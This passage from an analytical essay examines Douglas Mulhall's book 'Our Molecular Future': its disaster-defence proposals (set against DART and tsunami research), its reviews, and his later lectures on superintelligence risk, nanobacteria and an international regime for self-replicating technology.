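NASA has since tested a simpler defense against asteroids than Mulhall's molecular dismantling. On September 26, 2022, its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 170 meters wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. NASA (2022) reported that the impact shortened the orbit from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes. The agency had set a change of 73 seconds as the minimum for success. *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* refined the estimate to 33 minutes, give or take one. The spacecraft's momentum alone would have shortened the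 orbit by only about 7 minutes, and recoil from the debris it knocked loose supplied the rest.

NASA later announced that the crash had also altered both asteroids' path around the Sun by changing their speed by 11.7 micrometers per second. Multiplying that by ten years gives a shift of about four kilometers, whereas the Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometers. Didymos is about 800 meters across, so deflecting an asteroid of that size would take many such impacts, a much heavier one or a very long warning. Bostrom had mentioned another option in 2002, a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb.

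Early detection matters more to planetary defense than any molecular technology, and NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to look for dark asteroids and comets that are hard to see from the ground. According to ABC News' *Europe's Hera spacecraft begins close inspections of asteroid rammed by NASA* (2026), a European probe reached the DART crash site in time to begin close inspections by November 2026. Planetary defense is far from complete, but no part of it so far depends on assemblers.

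Tsunamis are a similar case. Howe lists giant waves sweeping the east coast of the United States among the book's attractions. The best-known scenario is the collapse of a volcano on La Palma in the Canary Islands. In 2001 Steven Ward and Simon Day calculated that a very large collapse could send waves of 10 to 25 meters to the Americas. Later modelers, including Finn Løvholt and colleagues in 2008, treated the landslide and the spread of the waves in more detail and found that the waves reaching the Americas would be smaller but still dangerous. The waves would take several hours to cross the Atlantic, so a warning could save many people in their path.

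Mulhall's forecast has held up better on disaster warnings, some of which AI has already improved. In 2024 Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported that their AI model could predict extreme river floods five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system could identify them on the day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI weather model into regular operation in February 2025. These programs do not copy themselves or control robots, so people could keep them and still give up the self-replicating machines that Joy feared.

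There is no equivalent of DART for large eruptions, and Mulhall's machines would make the most difference there if they worked. Freitas's energy figures give reason to doubt that they would. Radioactivity and heat flow in ordinary rock supply at most a few millionths of a watt per cubic meter, while the nanomachines he considered need at least 100,000 watts per cubic meter. The temperature changes more steeply near magma, but by his formula even a gradient a hundred times as steep would leave the supply more than a million times too small. A swarm that drew its energy from rock could hardly multiply fast enough to control a volcano.

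Removing the dust is more plausible, and machines that do not replicate could in principle do it. Freitas's nets would have to collect about 0.2 cubic kilometers of gray dust, whereas the eruptions in question throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometers of material. Much of that would fall to the ground on its own, but the fleet might still have to be far larger than Freitas's. Stored food could protect people from at least part of the resulting famine without any new technology.

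## How the book was received and what Mulhall said later

The known reviews of *Our Molecular Future* are few, mostly short and mostly unfavorable. The publisher had promised that the book would be to the 21st century what *Future Shock*, Alvin Toffler's 1970 bestseller about the strain of rapid change, was to the 20th, but none of these reviews praised it that highly. Mulhall kept lecturing about the same technologies, and by 2008 he was calling for an international body with some power over basic research, which put him closer to Joy's position than he had been in 2002.

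### What reviewers thought of it

Publishers Weekly, an American book trade magazine, found the book entertaining but closer to science fiction than science, and not particularly thought-provoking. The reviewer complained of repetition and missing detail, especially where Mulhall moves from better computers to robots that think, feel and reproduce. Missing detail weakens this book more than it would most popular forecasts, because its case against a ban depends on whether the proposed defenses would work.

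Two other notices are milder. Book News, which wrote annotations for libraries, called the speculation "somewhat scattershot" but recognized protection from natural disasters as a major theme. The abstract that Bezold reprinted from *Future Survey* summarizes the book without evaluating it. *Future Survey* was published by the World Future Society, whose magazine *The Futurist* had already carried Mulhall's article on surviving disasters.

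Howe wrote the longest and harshest review. To him the book read like two books fused together by a bolt of lightning, one a survey of technology and the other a warning about natural catastrophes. Apart from his objections on risk, he complained mainly that Mulhall had taken the survey almost entirely from news headlines. Mulhall reports, for example, that scientists can stop light and start it again, and that satellites in orbit can repair themselves. Howe agreed that both claims were true, but he was almost certain that the circumstances Mulhall left out made them far less impressive. He had a point about the light, because in the best-known experiments, from 2001, physicists held a pulse in a cloud of atoms for about a thousandth of a second.

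Howe also found that Mulhall often described the future in the present tense, so an inattentive reader could lose track of which inventions existed. This matters for the argument because readers who think a hoped-for machine already works will overestimate the protection available. Mulhall had explained in his notes that he mostly avoided scientific journals so that general readers could follow up his sources. Howe gave him some credit for accessibility and praised the illustrations and the short, subdivided chapters.

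Publishers Weekly thought the book too fanciful, but Howe thought parts of it too tame. He preferred futurists such as Damien Broderick, Hans Moravec and Kurzweil, who paid more attention to the Singularity, a predicted point at which superhuman intelligence transforms the world. If they were right, he wrote, ordinary humans still sheltering from volcanoes would be a sideshow. Both reviewers found the book short of supporting detail, and since they expected such different things from it, that complaint is probably not just a matter of taste.

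### The reading list, the award and the radio

The Foresight Institute includes the book in its reading list *Nanotechnology for the General Reader*. The entry mentions a review in the institute's newsletter, *Foresight Update*, but contains no opinion of the book. The list also includes an article by Michael Crichton, whose novel *Prey* (2002) is about a murderous swarm of tiny machines, so inclusion did not depend on optimism about the technology. Mulhall was one of the institute's supporters, and the listing is weak evidence of the book's quality.

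The book received some recognition in the science category of the 2003 Independent Publisher Book Awards, a competition for books from outside the large publishing groups. The Australian shop Better Read lists it as commended, but the online store Tertulia lists it as a finalist.

Mulhall probably reached more people through radio than through reviews of the book. In July 2002 he was a guest on Coast to Coast AM, a late-night program better known for UFOs and the paranormal, so he got a large audience but little expert scrutiny. According to the Art Bell Archive's summary of the interview, he tried to separate real nanotechnology research from media hype. The summary also describes "nanobacteria" as infectious organisms whose discovery had stunned health professionals and might lead to cures for hardened arteries. Three years later, Mulhall made nanobacteria the center of a plan to win public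 support for nanotechnology.

### Superintelligence in the 2005 lecture

In *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, Hughes, Mulhall and colleagues (2006) published versions of talks they had given at a workshop in Vermont in July 2005. The Terasem Movement hosted the workshop. Its president, Martine Rothblatt, had started a satellite radio business and chaired a biotechnology company. Max More, who had answered Joy in 2000, also spoke.

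Mulhall told the workshop that superintelligence would arrive between 2030 and 2040, and that it was both the biggest benefit and the biggest risk ahead. In December 2026 that period is still a few years off, but AI already solves famous open problems in mathematics and does a growing share of the leading AI companies' own research, so his dates look much more plausible than they did in 2005. By superintelligence he meant artificial systems, humans with enhanced brains, and mixtures of the two. *Robo sapiens*, the thinking robots in his book, had only human-level intelligence, but at the workshop he described beings that people could not understand, just as monkeys cannot understand people.

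His warning drew on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, a history that explains conquest by differences in weapons, immunity and technology. European settlers had destroyed whole civilizations in the Americas within decades, and Mulhall asked whether humans would be "the next Incas". He expected several kinds of superintelligence, some friendly and some not, which might go to war with one another. He offered no method for programming ethics into them, but asked whether anyone could and warned that people might otherwise end up "on the garbage pile".

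Mulhall also wrongly told the audience that nobody had faced the possibility of something above humanity, and that the idea appeared nowhere in writing about posthumans. Joy had written about a robot species displacing humans, and Mulhall had opened Part 2 of his own book with Bostrom's ranking, which placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

Mulhall proposed that people improve their record before superintelligent beings arrived to judge it, rather than rely on a technical safeguard. He said those beings would wonder why humans had depended on oil, slaughtered animals on a mass scale and run a medical system that waits until people are seriously ill. People should therefore replace oil, grow meat without animals and eradicate the worst diseases, to show that they were worth keeping.

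These policies may be good, but the reasoning for them is weak. Mulhall said people would not be able to influence such beings at all. Even if a good record could influence them, it would help only if they valued compassion and efficiency roughly as humans do. Making them do so is the problem of programming ethics, which he had left unsolved. The conquest of the Americas also fits his argument poorly, because the Incas did not fall because they had behaved badly.

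Mulhall's evidence on oil had the same fault Howe had complained about a year earlier. Citing news reports, he praised the Silicon Valley company Nanosolar for a thin solar film about five times more efficient and cheaper than any cell on the market. Nanosolar closed in 2013. Solar power became cheap, as he expected, but mostly through conventional silicon panels.

### Curing disease to win public trust

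Mulhall had a more immediate reason to fight disease. He thought something would inevitably go wrong with nanotechnology, and that frightened people might then turn against the whole field. If the technology had already saved billions of lives, he believed, they would weigh the accident against those lives and accept the risk. He therefore wanted the benefits to come first and to reach as many people as quickly as possible.

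This is a plan for keeping public support after an accident, but it would not make the accident less likely or less severe. It also shifts his emphasis from protection against nature, which had set his reply to Joy apart, to the promise of cures, which Kurzweil and More had already made.

To choose a target, Mulhall asked what most of the leading causes of death have in common, what accompanies precancerous conditions, and what almost everybody has by the age of 70. The first two questions led him to inflammation and rapid cell division. The third led him to calcification, the buildup of calcium phosphate in arteries, skin and organs where it does not belong. He argued that calcification could also account for the other two. Doctors had long regarded it as a result of disease or part of healing. Mulhall replied that scans could not show how calcification began in the smallest blood vessels,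 so doctors saw it only when a disease was well advanced and wrongly concluded that the disease had come first.

As evidence that the crystals cause harm, he cited a 2005 paper by a London group in *Circulation Research*, which found that calcium phosphate crystals make immune cells called macrophages release inflammatory signals. That supports part of his case. But the paper's title asks whether inflammation and calcification form "a vicious cycle", each making the other worse, and in such a cycle calcification need not be the root cause. Statins also pose a difficulty for his case, since they reduce heart attacks but tend to increase the calcium in coronary arteries.

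Mulhall attributed the calcification to nanobacteria, particles that build a hard calcium phosphate shell around themselves. *The Calcium Bomb*, a book he had written with Katja Hansen, links them to heart disease and cancer. In the lecture he called the name "completely wrong", because the particles were not bacteria, viruses or prions and seemed to lack enough DNA to reproduce in the normal way. He still described them as self-replicating, and reported the hypothesis that they were extremely primitive organisms, hundreds of millions of years old. He acknowledged that some scientists denied their existence, but said that many laboratories had grown them.

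In 2000, two years before *Our Molecular Future* was published, John Cisar and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health showed that growth in a laboratory dish was poor evidence that nanobacteria were alive. They found that nonliving molecules could start the same mineral growth. Crystals moved to a fresh dish seeded more crystals, so the particles seemed to breed. The DNA that the discoverers had attributed to nanobacteria matched that of a common laboratory contaminant.

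Two studies from 2008 largely settled whether nanobacteria are alive. Jan Martel and John Ding-E Young made particles of calcium carbonate, the mineral in chalk, that looked just like nanobacteria, including shapes resembling dividing cells. Similar particles from human blood withstood very high doses of radiation and contained no detectable bacterial DNA. Antibodies thought to bind to nanobacteria actually bound to albumin, an ordinary blood protein. Didier Raoult and colleagues identified the particles as a combination of mineral and fetuin, another blood protein. The particles are not organisms, but some researchers still study whether they contribute to disease.

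Mulhall also said that a medical treatment had reversed coronary calcification for the first time. He probably meant a 2004 study by Benedict Maniscalco and Karen Taylor, who gave heart patients an antibiotic, supplements and a chemical that binds calcium. Calcium scores fell in a little over half of the patients who finished. The study had no untreated group, so it could not show that the treatment was responsible, and a lower score would not by itself have meant fewer heart attacks. Mulhall wanted to build public trust in nanotechnology on one spectacular medical success, but other scientists had already given good reason to doubt the cause of disease he had chosen.

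### The 2008 lecture and the return to Joy

Three years later Mulhall spoke at another Terasem workshop, this time in the virtual world Second Life. He warned that the technologies required for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, could also produce weapons. Mulhall (2009), in *Cryonic Enabling Technology and the Bioweapons Risks*, credited Drexler, Joy and Kurzweil with setting out this dilemma. He concluded from their debate that conventional policing does not work, because a few people developing nanotechnologies in secret are very hard to detect.

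Like Joy, he drew a contrast with nuclear weapons, which require a huge infrastructure and give off radiation that helps inspectors track them. Even so, he called the treaties against their spread a "slow-moving failure". People had become complacent because the weapons had spread gradually without an immediate catastrophe. Governments had exploded hundreds of nuclear bombs in the open air before deciding it was a bad idea, but he thought the first open-air test of an engineered virus could itself be catastrophic.

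Mulhall saw the nanoparticles that manufacturers were already putting into shirts, tires and car parts as an early warning. In 2001 he had spoken at an Institute of Medicine workshop where participants discussed their possible side effects. By 2008, he said, researchers had found that some long carbon nanotubes behave like asbestos and can cause a form of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen, while industry leaders dismissed the danger. This warning has held up better than his claims about nanobacteria. That year a Japanese team produced mesothelioma by injecting nanotubes into mice bred to be prone to cancer, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency later classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. The danger also complicates his earlier plans, since the tunnels in his list of disaster defenses would need very large quantities of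 carbon nanotubes.

Mulhall had little confidence in existing institutions. A committee of the US National Academies had recommended a wide range of measures against biological threats in 2006 and then disbanded. When Mulhall asked one of the study's coordinators about progress, she told him that the proposal for open exchange of scientific information was being actively considered and that universities had become more aware of the threat. He doubted that openness could work, because dictatorships would ignore the rules, national security agencies depend on secrecy, and companies conceal inventions until they can patent them. He also complained that Foresight and similar organizations were discussing the problem without acting on it.

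Mulhall concluded that only a global regime had a chance of managing the risk, and the best proposal he had heard was Rothblatt's, from the 2005 workshop. Rothblatt wanted a treaty organization called INTERET, short for International Replicating Technology. It would control intellectual property in self-replicating technology and, to some degree, basic research. Laboratories under its authority would compete with one another, and each member country would have to enforce the organization's exclusive rights at home. Mulhall admitted that many details remained open. He wanted the work to begin before anyone invented a self-replicator, which he thought was "very close now", though no general-purpose assembler has appeared since.

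Mulhall now agreed with Joy almost completely about the problem. Both believed that small groups could acquire destructive power that had once belonged to states, and that controls designed for nuclear weapons would miss these groups. They still disagreed about what to do. Joy wanted people to stop some lines of research and accept inspections to verify that they had stopped, while Mulhall wanted the research to continue under an international authority. But an authority that can decide who does basic research also limits the pursuit of knowledge. Mulhall had favored scientific freedom over intellectual property restrictions in his book, but he now endorsed a plan that would use intellectual property to control scientists. He had also moved away from the Foresight guidelines, whose drafters had declined to support any treaty.

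Mulhall came closest to supporting relinquishment in a note he added to the published lecture. Rothblatt had identified stable, existing technologies that could make cryonics possible without dangerous new ones, and Mulhall asked whether scientists would limit themselves to these. He didn't answer, though he had argued that life extension would not help civilization if it depended on technologies that might wipe out billions of people.

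INTERET would face the same problem as Joy's inspections. A government can refuse a laboratory a license, but someone working secretly in a garage will not apply for one, and Mulhall had just argued that such people are very hard to detect. Perhaps for this reason, he also wanted exoskeletons, personal protection against viruses and "super immune systems" in case the controls failed. People equipped this way would resemble the disaster-proof people of his article in *The Futurist*, except that the danger would now come from other people's technology. The defenses would have to be ready before the weapons were, and Joy had rejected defensive shields partly because he did not believe anyone could develop them in time.
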